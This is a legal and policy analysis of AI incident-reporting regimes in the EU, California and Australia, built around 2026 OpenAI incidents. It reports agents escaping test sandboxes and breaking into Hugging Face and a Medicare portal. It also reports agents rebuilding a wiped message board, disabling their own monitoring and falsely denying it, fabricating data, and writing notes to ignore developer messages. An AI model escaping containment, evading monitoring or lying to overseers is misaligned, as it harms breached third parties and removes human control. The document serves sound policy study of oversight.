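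OpenAI might have found the posts sooner by looking for them. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) notes that the Code's list of monitoring methods includes watching public forums, software repositories and social media for patterns in how a model is used. But the list is optional, so a company can follow the Code without using that method.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

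In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had reduced the safeguards that normally make them refuse such work and ran them in sandboxes that were meant to have no internet access. The models got online anyway and, without being told to attack a real company, broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to the test.

A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, also took part. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives these dates:

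- **Late May:** an internal team sees agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- **5 July:** after the agents' activity causes an outage, OpenAI's security team opens an incident. It closes some of the routes the agents were using, and its repairs also wipe the message board.
- **8 July:** the agents rebuild the message board and get back online.
- **10 July:** an agent finds exposed Hugging Face login credentials. Over the following days, agents break into the company's systems.
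- **16 July:** Hugging Face publicly discloses the intrusion.
- **19 July:** a security alert at OpenAI flags unusual activity.
- **20 July:** OpenAI connects the activity to Hugging Face.
- **21 July:** OpenAI publicly discloses its role.

Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself. For at least four days, it knew that an AI agent had attacked it, while the company running the agent had not yet linked the attack to its agent. A law that relies on the developer to report incidents would have produced no report in that period.

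OpenAI also had an earlier warning that it did not use. The leaders of the July security response did not know how significant the messages seen in May were. This matters legally because the Code's deadlines start when a company becomes aware that its model was involved in an incident. For the Hugging Face intrusion, the natural start date is 20 July, since nobody had broken in by May. In another case, a company and the AI Office could disagree over whether the company was "aware" of something only a few researchers had seen.

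In a 28 July update to its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said that the agents had also got into four accounts on four other services. They relayed traffic through one and stored data in another. OpenAI said it was notifying the owners of the services directly, and it told the maker of the software whose flaws the agents had exploited. These companies could act on the warnings, which did not have to go through a regulator first.

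### Which report the Commission received

News reports conflict on whether OpenAI reported the wiki episode. On 7 September, three days after the researchers published their findings, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, citing Reuters, describes this as a report on the wiki episode, and Hennis assumes the same. But on 18 September Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face incident but not the wiki episode.

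Euractiv is probably right. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) also covers Regnier's remarks of 7 September. In its account, Regnier was discussing the wiki when he said the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI, but he did not say which incident the report covered. If OpenAI had already filed its Hugging Face report, he could have meant that one, and a journalist writing about the wiki could easily have misunderstood him. Euractiv's article is later and more specific, and it links to Euractiv's own coverage of Regnier's remarks as its source on the wiki.

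Hennis argues that the wiki episode does not obviously meet the Act's definition of a serious incident, and he treats OpenAI's supposed report of it as an example of a company reporting more than it must. If OpenAI filed no such report, the episode suggests the opposite. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" rather narrowly, since the one episode the company reported seems to be the worst.

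Regnier did not say when the report arrived or which article of the Act it was filed under. If it concerned Hugging Face, the date matters because the Code's five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach would have expired on 25 July, counting from the day OpenAI made the connection. OpenAI had made the incident public by then, but a public statement is not a report to the AI Office, and a report under the Code needs more detail than OpenAI's first post contained.

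### Did the Act require a report on Hugging Face?

*The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, by Küsters of the Centre for European Policy (cep), a think tank, argues that the EU reporting duty probably did not apply to the break-in. Küsters reasons that Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market, and that the break-in happened during an internal test of an unreleased model. The reporting duty in Article 55 applies to providers of models already on the market. He concludes that there was no clear channel for reporting the incident to the AI Office.

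Küsters considers this gap structural because companies run their most demanding tests of dangerous abilities before release. He compares AI with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones. He wants the Commission to clarify how companies should report serious incidents during testing, whether through the Code, guidance or a separate mechanism.

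Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in, but that the Act may not cover future incidents, even very similar ones.

The Commission told MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, that internal use of a model, including the testing at OpenAI and Anthropic, might count as placing it on the market. It plans to judge each incident separately. Counting internal use this way would be consistent with the Commission's earlier guidance that a company cannot keep a model with systemic risk outside the rules by using it only internally. OpenAI describes its research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so the research model may well carry systemic risk too.

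There are good objections to this approach. In ordinary language, a company that keeps a model in its own laboratory has not put it on a market. If every internal test counted as placing a model on the market, the exemption for testing would cover little, at least for the most capable models. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that judging incidents case by case does not give companies legal certainty. He thinks lawmakers would have to update the Act if the exemption turned out to cover models that escape from tests.

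Another argument avoids the question of what counts as a market. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, told MLex that the Act cannot leave a "regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. On this view, Article 2(8) exempts the test but not the break-in, which was no longer part of it. The argument is attractive as policy, since Hugging Face suffered the same intrusion whether or not the model was for sale, but it is weaker as law. Even if the exemption ended when the agents escaped, Article 55 would still apply only to providers of models on the market, and escaping from a sandbox does not place a model on the market.

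### What the released model changes

The AI Office's strongest argument for a duty to report is based on GPT-5.6 Sol's role. Article 2(8) exempts testing done before a model goes on the market, but OpenAI had already released GPT-5.6 Sol. Article 55 therefore required OpenAI to report any serious incident the model caused, even inside the company's own laboratory.

OpenAI signed the Code, which generally treats a version of a model with reduced safeguards as the same model. OpenAI could still argue that it was testing a different version because the safeguards were reduced, but that argument would be weak.

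OpenAI's descriptions of GPT-5.6 Sol's role have varied. In its first statement in July, OpenAI attributed the incident to "a combination of OpenAI models" and named GPT-5.6 Sol first. In its August account, it attributed the main break-in to agents running the research model, and said that GPT-5.6 Sol's agents reproduced one of the attacks and copied some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.

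If the August account is right, the duty to report might cover only a small part of what happened. A company could in theory report the copied test data and leave out the much larger break-in that made the copying possible, though the Code's requirement to describe the chain of events makes such a report hard to write. Still, the case for a duty to report is weaker when the released model only joined an incident than when it started one.

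If OpenAI had run the same test with the research model alone, the agents could have done nearly everything they did in July, and Hugging Face would have needed the same repairs. But the incident would have involved no released model, so the AI Office would have had to rely on the Commission's view that internal use can count as market placement. A company that wanted to limit its reporting duties could keep its released models out of such tests.

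That would make the law weakest for internal models, where information is scarcest because customers and outside researchers cannot examine them as they can released models. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI note that a developer's internal models are often more capable than its public ones and may run with fewer safeguards. They expect that gap to grow as companies use their own models to speed up research.

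### Was the harm serious enough?

The argument over Article 2(8) is only about which models the duty covers. Even for a covered model, OpenAI would have had to report the break-in only if it was a serious incident, meaning that it led to one of the four harms in Article 3(49).

None of the four fits well. Nobody was killed or hurt, and the break-in does not seem to have caused a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The agents obtained a limited amount of private data, which might breach obligations that protect fundamental rights, but the Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems requires significant interference on a large scale. A regulator could count the time and money Hugging Face spent on repairs as harm to property, but Arnold and Llerena describe the financial harm as limited.

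The Code fits much better because it has a separate category for serious cybersecurity breaches, with a five-day reporting deadline. OpenAI had agreed to follow the Code, so reporting the Hugging Face intrusion was the obvious way to honour that commitment, even if the Act did not require a report. The filing therefore does not prove that OpenAI thought the law required it to report.

A company that has not signed the Code could argue that the model was unreleased and that the harm did not meet the Act's definition. The AI Office would have to defeat both arguments.

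### Security incidents and misalignment findings

OpenAI gave a different reason for its silence about the wiki. It said it had classed the episode as misalignment (a model behaving in ways its developer did not intend) and treated it like earlier examples it had published as research. It had handled the Hugging Face case as a security incident, following the standard procedures for containing an intrusion and telling the people affected.

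OpenAI said in a post on X that it was "past time for us to define standards" for sharing misalignment incidents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*. The company added that it was working on the issue with dozens of government agencies around the world.

One could object that OpenAI had already signed the Code, whose safety chapter, including its reporting deadlines, had applied since August 2025, according to The Next Web. This objection is strong for any break-in that OpenAI might have called misalignment. It is weak for the wiki, which The Next Web concedes does not fit cleanly into any of the Code's categories and for which the Code sets no deadline.

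The AI Office might still have learned about the wiki through the Code, though more slowly. Hennis notes that near misses can require a company to reassess its safety framework and can also lead to an updated Model Report for the AI Office. This would work only if OpenAI accepted that the wiki episode could have led to a serious incident and that the Act covered the models involved. The Next Web found that neither the company nor the Commission had publicly addressed whether those models had been released.

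OpenAI's distinction makes some sense. Researchers often find odd behaviour in models, and a regulator that received reports of every example would soon stop reading them. An intrusion into another company's servers also needs a faster response than a model cheating on a coding exercise.

But the distinction doesn't reliably show who needs a warning, because behaviour that is a research finding in May can become a security incident by July. The agents that attacked Hugging Face shared what they had learned on an improvised message board much like the German wiki. OpenAI's security team wiped that board in early July without knowing how important it was, and the agents rebuilt it within days. A report covering only the security flaw and its repair would have left out the behaviour that allowed the attack to resume.

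The wiki's owner also had an interest in knowing where the thousands of unwanted posts came from. It did not matter to the owner whether OpenAI filed the episode under security or research, or that the episode caused no measurable harm.

### OpenAI's disclosure framework

OpenAI published its promised framework on 16 September, with six new examples of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* presents it as voluntary. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and the company's safety and alignment teams then assign it to one of three tracks, according to Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*:

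| Track | Target for public disclosure |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation, generally for complex cases involving third parties | Longer, with no fixed number of days reported |

OpenAI says it may publish an initial notice before it finishes an investigation, but that security, legal duties and the need to let others fix flaws can delay the details. When an incident's significance is uncertain, the framework favours disclosure. OpenAI wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers, standards bodies and regulators.

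The framework covers much more than the law does. In one of the six examples, which closely resembles the start of the forty-server case, a model searched public code for exposed access keys and tried to use disposable email accounts. When it still could not get the company earnings data it had been asked for, it made up the figures. In another, a group of agents uploaded a workbook to public file-hosting sites so that other agents could retrieve it, although their instructions allowed only local files. An unreleased model wrote instructions into its own notes to ignore messages from its developer, and OpenAI found 27 affected summaries.

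None of these would clearly count as a serious incident under the EU's definition. They are the kind of early sign that a harm-based law misses, and other laboratories could look for the same behaviour in their own models.

The framework's weakness is its timing. OpenAI might have put the Hugging Face, wiki and RubyGems episodes on the slowest track because all three involved third parties. The six-day and 12-day targets would then not have applied to any of the episodes that led to the framework. An initial notice could solve this problem, but Fried and Sabin describe it as optional.

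Fast disclosure also depends on someone noticing and flagging a case. The earliest of the six examples dates from October 2025, about eleven months before the public learned of it.

OpenAI also decides for itself what to disclose. An employee who disagrees with a decision to keep an incident private can raise it with senior leadership. If the Reuters account of the wiki is right, senior leadership already knew about that episode and kept it private, so this safeguard might not have helped.

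The framework does not replace the duty to report to the AI Office. Public disclosure can reach a rival laboratory or a cloud company that would never see a confidential report. A confidential report can include details that would be dangerous to publish, and under the Code it must explain what the company is doing about the problem. The Code's five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach could also pass before the framework's fastest target. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the company had acted voluntarily because the industry had no common framework with explicit disclosure standards.

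### The AI Office's information requests

The AI Office has begun asking companies questions without waiting for reports. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers of general-purpose models. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. The Commission told MLex that it had sent requests to more than 30 companies worldwide.

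Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described the requests in two speeches in October. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. On security, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office asked whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. Virkkunen did not name the companies in her Dublin speech on 14 October.

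Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported the same day that the EU was investigating OpenAI over Hugging Face and Anthropic over a model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, also during tests. According to Constantin, both companies had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. It is unclear whether these requests were part of the August round or came later.

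The Anthropic case raises the same legal problem as the Hugging Face case, because Article 2(8) might exempt the tests. One of Anthropic's incidents involved a model below California's computing threshold for frontier models. Such a model could still exceed the EU's threshold, which is ten times lower, so an incident involving one might be reportable in the EU but not under California's law.

Unlike the reporting duty, a formal request doesn't depend on first proving that a serious incident occurred. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell models that the Act covers, so the AI Office can ask how they test and contain their models. The Next Web notes that the Commission can also fine a company for supplying incomplete information. But a company might still refuse to answer questions about a model it has never released, which would reopen the dispute over Article 2(8).

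Requests also come late. The AI Office sent its first ones more than a month after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, and it could ask about the break-in only because it already knew about it. The public learned of the wiki and RubyGems incidents from outside researchers in September. An August request about general security practices might have led OpenAI to mention those incidents, but only if the questions were broad enough and the company volunteered more than the minimum.

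Some lawyers doubt that the AI Office can do much with the answers. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer who sits on Ireland's AI advisory council, told MLex that the office can only impose fines and cannot keep a model off the European market. But the Act also lets the Commission require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. Scannell argued, more convincingly, that a restriction may achieve little if people can still get the model online. It would achieve even less against a research model that was never on the market.

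As of early December 2026, the inquiries do not appear to have led to a finding, fine or order against either company. The Commission also does not appear to have ruled generally on whether Article 2(8) covers a model that escapes from a test.

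## California's lawsuit over loss-of-control incidents

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the company had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Attorney General Rob Bonta based the case on unfair competition and public nuisance law. He does not appear to be seeking penalties under SB 53, the state's AI incident reporting law, and few of the alleged incidents seem to meet that law's definition of a critical safety incident.

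### What the state alleges

California Attorney General Bonta filed *People v. OpenAI* in San Francisco Superior Court against the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls, OpenAI Group PBC. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring. It also alleges that OpenAI removed protections from models during experiments while assuring the public that it strictly controlled those experiments. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

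The complaint centres on the July break-in at Hugging Face. It alleges that about 1,200 agents used a message board and about 700 of them then attacked the company, taking roughly 17,600 actions in two and a half days (Headwaters Wire, *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites*, 2026). Bonta argues that the attack was foreseeable, not a freak accident caused by "rogue" AI, because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment they could escape.

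The complaint also describes attacks on public information websites, software code databases and foreign government databases that hold health information. In another alleged incident, swarms of experimental agents attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems. An administrator can usually create accounts, change permissions and switch off security tools, so agents with that access might be able to weaken the controls meant to contain them.

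OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone (2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*) that the company had strengthened its safeguards, published technical and independent reports, and worked constructively with Bonta's office. Anthropic and Meta systems also intruded on outsiders that summer, but those incidents are not evidence against the allegation that OpenAI misled people about its own safeguards.

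### Eighty incidents and 27 disclosures

The complaint puts the number of losses of control at "over 80", while Bonta's press release puts it at "at least 80". Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026) puts the number disclosed at 28.

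The 27 are therefore public disclosures, like the six cases that OpenAI published in September, rather than reports to Cal OES, the state agency that receives reports under SB 53. SB 53 does not require companies to publish individual incidents, so a company could meet its reporting duties without disclosing any of its incidents to the public.

The gap between 27 and 80 also does not show that OpenAI illegally withheld about 53 reports. The count depends on what OpenAI treats as a loss of control, a term that SB 53 does not define. Both a brief sandbox escape that harmed nobody and an intrusion into another company's servers might count towards the 80.

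### Unfair competition and public nuisance

The complaint's title page cites section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code and section 3494 of the Civil Code as legal grounds. Section 17200 is part of California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Section 3494 allows public officials to act against a public nuisance, which is an interference with rights that a community or a large number of people share.

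The title page does not list SB 53, and the penalties also suggest that Bonta is not suing under it. He seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law, whereas SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation. Bonta could still argue, without seeking SB 53's penalties, that OpenAI broke that law, because the Unfair Competition Law's ban on "unlawful" practices lets a plaintiff rely on breaches of other laws.

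Much of the complaint concerns what OpenAI told the public. If OpenAI promised constant oversight and did not provide it, Bonta can argue that the promise was deceptive even if the agents injured nobody.

The nuisance claim concerns future danger. Bonta argues that OpenAI's conduct could put critical infrastructure, institutions and the public at risk, and he wants a judge to order changes. This claim may be harder to win because he must persuade the court that experiments inside a private company interfere with a public right, and OpenAI will probably reply that its new safeguards have removed the danger.

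Bonta had practical reasons to choose these laws. Cal OES had already concluded that the Hugging Face break-in was not reportable, so accusing OpenAI of illegally failing to report it would have contradicted another state agency. Bonta also wants a court order that changes how OpenAI tests its models, whereas SB 53's penalties would punish a past failure.

The fines might total only $400,000 if a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant. They might be much larger if the court instead counted misleading statements or the people who received them. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations.

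### Which incidents meet SB 53's definition

The table compares the incidents in the complaint with SB 53's tests, mainly injury or more than $1 billion in damage from a single incident.

| Alleged incident | Reportable under SB 53? |
|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Probably not, because it injured nobody and the damage was far below $1 billion |
| Attacks on code databases and information websites | Probably not, for the same reasons |
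| Attacks on foreign health databases | Not unless someone suffered physical injury as a result; a privacy breach is not enough |
| Administrator-level access to OpenAI's systems | Possibly, if the agents deceived OpenAI to get round its controls and materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Agents suppressing alerts and disabling monitoring | Possibly, on the same conditions |
| Other losses of control during testing | Not unless they caused injury or met the conditions on deception |

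The state's best argument relies on the last category of critical safety incident, deception of the developer, which requires no injury. According to Boone, the complaint cites OpenAI's disclosure that agents working inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring. One agent then falsely denied weakening the monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026). These agents were doing routine work, so SB 53's exception for evaluations designed to elicit deception would probably not apply.

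OpenAI said the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, meaning the agents tried too hard to finish their tasks. Under SB 53, the deception must materially increase catastrophic risk, but it need not be malicious. Either side's argument about risk could succeed. The state could argue that a model that switches off its monitoring and lies about it has begun to evade human control. OpenAI could answer that an agent doing routine work was nowhere near causing 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

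The administrator-level access raises a similar question, because agents can gain such access without deceiving anyone, for example by using a password that someone left exposed.

### Why there may have been no reports

It is not publicly known whether OpenAI filed any reports with Cal OES. If it filed none, the most likely reason it didn't report most of the 80 incidents is that they injured nobody, so it had no duty to report them.

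OpenAI may also have learned of some incidents too late to give a useful warning. Several state attorneys general wrote to the company on 4 August that it had connected its agents to the Hugging Face break-in only after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and told the FBI (*MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face*, 2026).

But late discovery would only postpone a duty to report, since SB 53's 15-day deadline runs from the day of discovery. OpenAI says it made the connection on 20 July. If the break-in had been a critical safety incident, the report would have been due on 4 August, the day the attorneys general sent their letter.

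It is less clear what OpenAI knew before July. The letter quotes press reports that an agent had left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, on how to escape OpenAI's internal constraints. In earlier tests, monitoring systems had been disconnected. The complaint alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs of escape in the weeks before the attack. The difference matters for any reporting duty because a company that saw the signs and carried on had discovered the incident, while one that missed them arguably had not.

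A third possibility is that OpenAI failed to report some incidents it was required to report. The cases of possible deception are the most likely examples, but someone would have to show that each one met every part of the definition. The complaint's introduction accuses OpenAI of obstructing Bonta's investigation, which is separate from missing a deadline at Cal OES.

### How the state found out

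Hugging Face and OpenAI publicly disclosed the July break-in. Bonta's office announced an investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September. OpenAI later told the office about the 80 losses of control.

Bonta says OpenAI held back most of the details. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of "a few dozen external communications" that described selected incidents in general terms. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, quotes the complaint's charge that OpenAI withheld "the full universe of incidents known to the company". OpenAI may have had good reasons for some redactions, such as protecting companies that had not yet fixed their security flaws. If the communications were warnings to those companies, some victims knew more about the incidents than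 the state did.

Cal OES would have struggled to obtain the same information, because SB 53 gives it no power to demand details. The Attorney General can issue subpoenas, but he needs to know there is something to investigate. If Hugging Face had not noticed the July intrusion and made it public, California might never have asked OpenAI how often it lost control of its agents.

The lawsuit may also make companies more guarded. OpenAI gave investigators a figure that appeared within weeks in a public complaint against the company. Wei and Heim's finding that companies report less when they expect punishment suggests that other laboratories will answer such questions more narrowly. But OpenAI had little reason to reveal the figure until the state began to investigate, so a purely cooperative system might never have produced it.

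### OpenAI's own promises

A company's published commitments can require more than the reporting law does. According to Headwaters Wire, the complaint alleges that OpenAI failed to carry out the continuous, robust monitoring that its Preparedness Framework calls for. The framework is the document that sets out how OpenAI handles severe risks. Bonta could have sought SB 53's penalty for breaking a published safety framework, but he would have had to show that the monitoring promise was part of that framework and covered internal experiments.

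In a separate claim under SB 53, the AI watchdog group The Midas Project argues that OpenAI committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but did not do so for its latest models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). Because such assessments describe dangers in advance, the state would not have learned about the 80 incidents from them even if OpenAI had published them all.

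OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which has a section on external reporting, could matter in a similar way. Most of the 80 incidents would have reached Cal OES under a promise there to report every loss of control, provided OpenAI kept it, but not under a promise to report only what the law requires.

### Changing the definition

In August, three months before the lawsuit, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Critics suspected that the company wanted to burden its competitors. A wider reporting duty could cost smaller developers proportionally more, because each would need staff to detect, classify and report incidents, while OpenAI already has teams doing similar work for its public disclosures. But SB 53 covers only companies that train very large models, and OpenAI, with more than 80 known losses of control, would have much to report itself. Its motives are also a poor guide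 to whether a particular amendment would work.

Governor Newsom had given state agencies until 16 November, the day Bonta sued, to recommend ways to expand incident reporting. To cover the Hugging Face break-in, an amendment would have to remove the injury requirement at least when a model enters someone else's computer system without permission. Such a rule would be easier to apply than a general duty to report every "loss of control", because a company can usually tell whether its agent entered another system, even when it disputes whether it had lost control.

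For incidents that stay inside a laboratory, the state could require a count and short descriptions every three months instead of immediate reports. Developers could send these alongside the summaries of internal risk that large developers already send to Cal OES. Immediate reports of every failed sandbox might overwhelm officials with minor cases. But developers should probably report promptly when an agent gains administrator-level access to their critical systems, even if it never reaches the internet, because it may be able to disable the monitoring that later reports depend on.

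## The breach of Australia's Medicare statistics portal

An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website on 19 June 2026, but the prime minister's office did not learn of it until around 19 September. OpenAI took most of those three months to notice and report the breach. The Australian government took another nine days to pass the warning to its own senior officials. None of the four reporting regimes clearly required anyone to tell Australia.

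The website was the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which gives researchers and the public aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies. The agency Services Australia runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

### Timeline

Much of the detail comes from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, released them to parliament on 23 November after a senator asked for them. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives this sequence, in Australian time:

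- **19 June, about 4 to 5 a.m.:** an internal OpenAI agent is researching medical spending. It fails to get non-public data from another health agency, turns to the Medicare portal and obtains both public and non-public data there.
- **By 12 August:** OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach internally, after a review of billions of past agent runs.
- **10 September, 2:42 a.m.:** OpenAI emails a Services Australia address meant for cybersecurity tips from the public.
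- **11 September, 2:12 p.m.:** staff find the email during a daily check of the inbox.
- **14 September:** after a weekend, staff begin checking whether the security flaw that OpenAI described is real.
- **15 September:** they confirm that it is.
- **About 19 September:** the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach.

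The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency, knew sooner. Services Australia told it on 15 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on reporting by the Guardian. Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, although the company had offered a briefing in its email 12 days earlier.

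Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September, after a phone call with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman had met Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, earlier that month, but Marles says Altman did not mention the breach.

OpenAI's email came 83 days after the agent breached the portal, measured in either US or Australian time. Many reports count 84 days because they use the US date for the breach, 18 June, and the Australian date for the email, 10 September.

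### What OpenAI and the government agree on

OpenAI and the Australian government agree that the agent gained unauthorised access, and both say there is no evidence that it saw patient records or other personal information. OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend", according to *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Fortune. Marles called the information the agent accessed "not particularly sensitive" and said the government had since published it.

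Albanese and OpenAI seemed at first to disagree about whether the agent had changed anything. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) reported that Albanese accused the agent of writing files to an internal server, while OpenAI's published account mentioned only reading statistics and file names. But the email of 10 September, which ministers later released, said that the model had created "a small test file" and read it back. The remaining dispute is whether the agent wrote anything else. OpenAI had told Services Australia about the test file but left it out of its first public account.

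Accounts also differ on whether the agent accessed other government systems. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) described three others as potentially compromised. By November, the Guardian was reporting that the agent had accessed all three, according to *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

OpenAI no longer defends the way it gave notice. It apologised on 29 September, saying it had planned to give the agencies a detailed account after finishing its investigation but should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The email it eventually sent was five paragraphs long, and the company could probably have sent something like it in August.

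### Three separate delays

| Delay | Dates | Length | Could a reporting deadline have shortened it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI detects the breach | 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days | No, because reporting clocks start at discovery or later |
| OpenAI notifies Australia | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days | Yes |
| The warning reaches senior officials | 10 September to about 19 September | 9 days | Only if the law also set deadlines for officials |

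The first two figures are approximate because OpenAI may have discovered the breach some days before it made the record.

Detection took the longest, and a reporting deadline that runs from discovery does not shorten it. OpenAI found the breach only because the Hugging Face intrusion prompted it to review earlier activity. Without that review, it might never have known it had anything to report. Ax Sharma, a security researcher quoted in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026), thought the main lesson was how long both OpenAI and the Australian government took to detect the incident. A duty to monitor agents while they run would address this delay more directly than a duty to report.

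A deadline would have helped with notification. If Australia had already had a suitable reporting law and OpenAI discovered the breach on 12 August, a 72-hour deadline like New York's would have required a report by 15 August, 26 days before the actual email. The five-day deadline in the EU's Code of Practice would have required one by 17 August, and California's 15-day deadline by 27 August.

An earlier report would have been useful even though it could not have stopped the agent, which had finished in June. The flaw stayed open all summer, and other intruders could have found it. Once the government understood the problem, it closed the portal and moved the data to more secure systems. With an earlier report, it might have done so almost four weeks sooner.

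The email was handled badly partly because of where OpenAI sent it and how OpenAI framed it. It reached Services Australia as a message about a "security vulnerability", in an inbox that was checked once a day. Staff tested whether the flaw existed, as they would with any tip, which was reasonable for a bug report. But OpenAI was also telling the government that an OpenAI agent had already been inside a government system, and somebody senior needed to know that before the tests were finished.

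A reporting law can help here by naming a recipient whose staff expect such reports. It can also set a deadline, as China does with its one-hour limit for provincial officials. Australia's response paused for a weekend and the report took nine days to move up the hierarchy, which would be hard to reconcile with any such deadline.

### Whether anyone had to tell Australia

| Regime | Did it require OpenAI to report the breach? | Would the recipient have had to tell Australia? |
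|---|---|---|
| European Union | Probably not under the AI Act; arguably under the voluntary Code | No |
| California | Almost certainly not | No |
| New York | No, because the law was not yet in force | No |
| China | Almost certainly not | No |

The argument for a report is strongest in the EU, because an agent's break-in at a government portal arguably counts as a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code, which OpenAI signed. If it does, the AI Office might have received a report by 17 August. But taking non-sensitive statistics doesn't fit any of the Act's four harms well.

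As in the Hugging Face case, the argument for a duty to report depends partly on the kind of model involved, which is unclear. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Terms of Reference* describes a "non-public OpenAI model". The argument is stronger if this was a released model with its safeguards reduced than if it was a new research model.

Even if the AI Office had received a report on time, it might not have told Australia, because the AI Act does not require it to warn a foreign government when an AI agent has entered that government's systems.

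The breach met none of California's reporting criteria. It injured nobody, cost far less than $1 billion and, on the published facts, did not involve the agent deceiving OpenAI. It also put nobody in imminent danger, so SB 53's 24-hour reporting rule did not apply. Cal OES has no duty to inform other countries about the reports it receives.

New York will use the same definition from January 2027, so a similar breach next year would not be reportable there either. If a report did reach the state's DIGIT office, the office could arguably share it with Australia but would not have to. China's rules protect China's own networks and public interest, and this breach affected neither.

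Public accounts do not show whether any American or European authority knew about the breach before September. The EU's AI Office had an opportunity to find out when it sent its first formal questions to AI companies on 24 August, 12 days after OpenAI recorded the breach. A full answer about security might have mentioned it, but the AI Office would have had no obligation to tell the Australian government.

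### Did Australian law require notice?

Australian law probably did not require OpenAI to report the breach. The country's general breach-notification laws place the duty mainly on the organisation that holds the data or runs the system, which here was Services Australia. The privacy rules would also be hard to apply because nobody has found that the agent accessed personal information.

The government's response also suggests that no clear reporting duty existed. It asked its review to examine notification requirements for AI firms, and the review recommended that ministers "consider" mandatory reporting. However, the government has not published the review's findings, so readers cannot check its legal analysis.

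Albanese said in September that he would seek urgent advice on whether the break-in involved possible offences and on a referral to the federal police. By November, the Guardian had reported that OpenAI would not face criminal penalties. A journalist asked Albanese whether this was because the company had not technically broken the law, and he did not answer directly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

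### The taskforce and the rapid review

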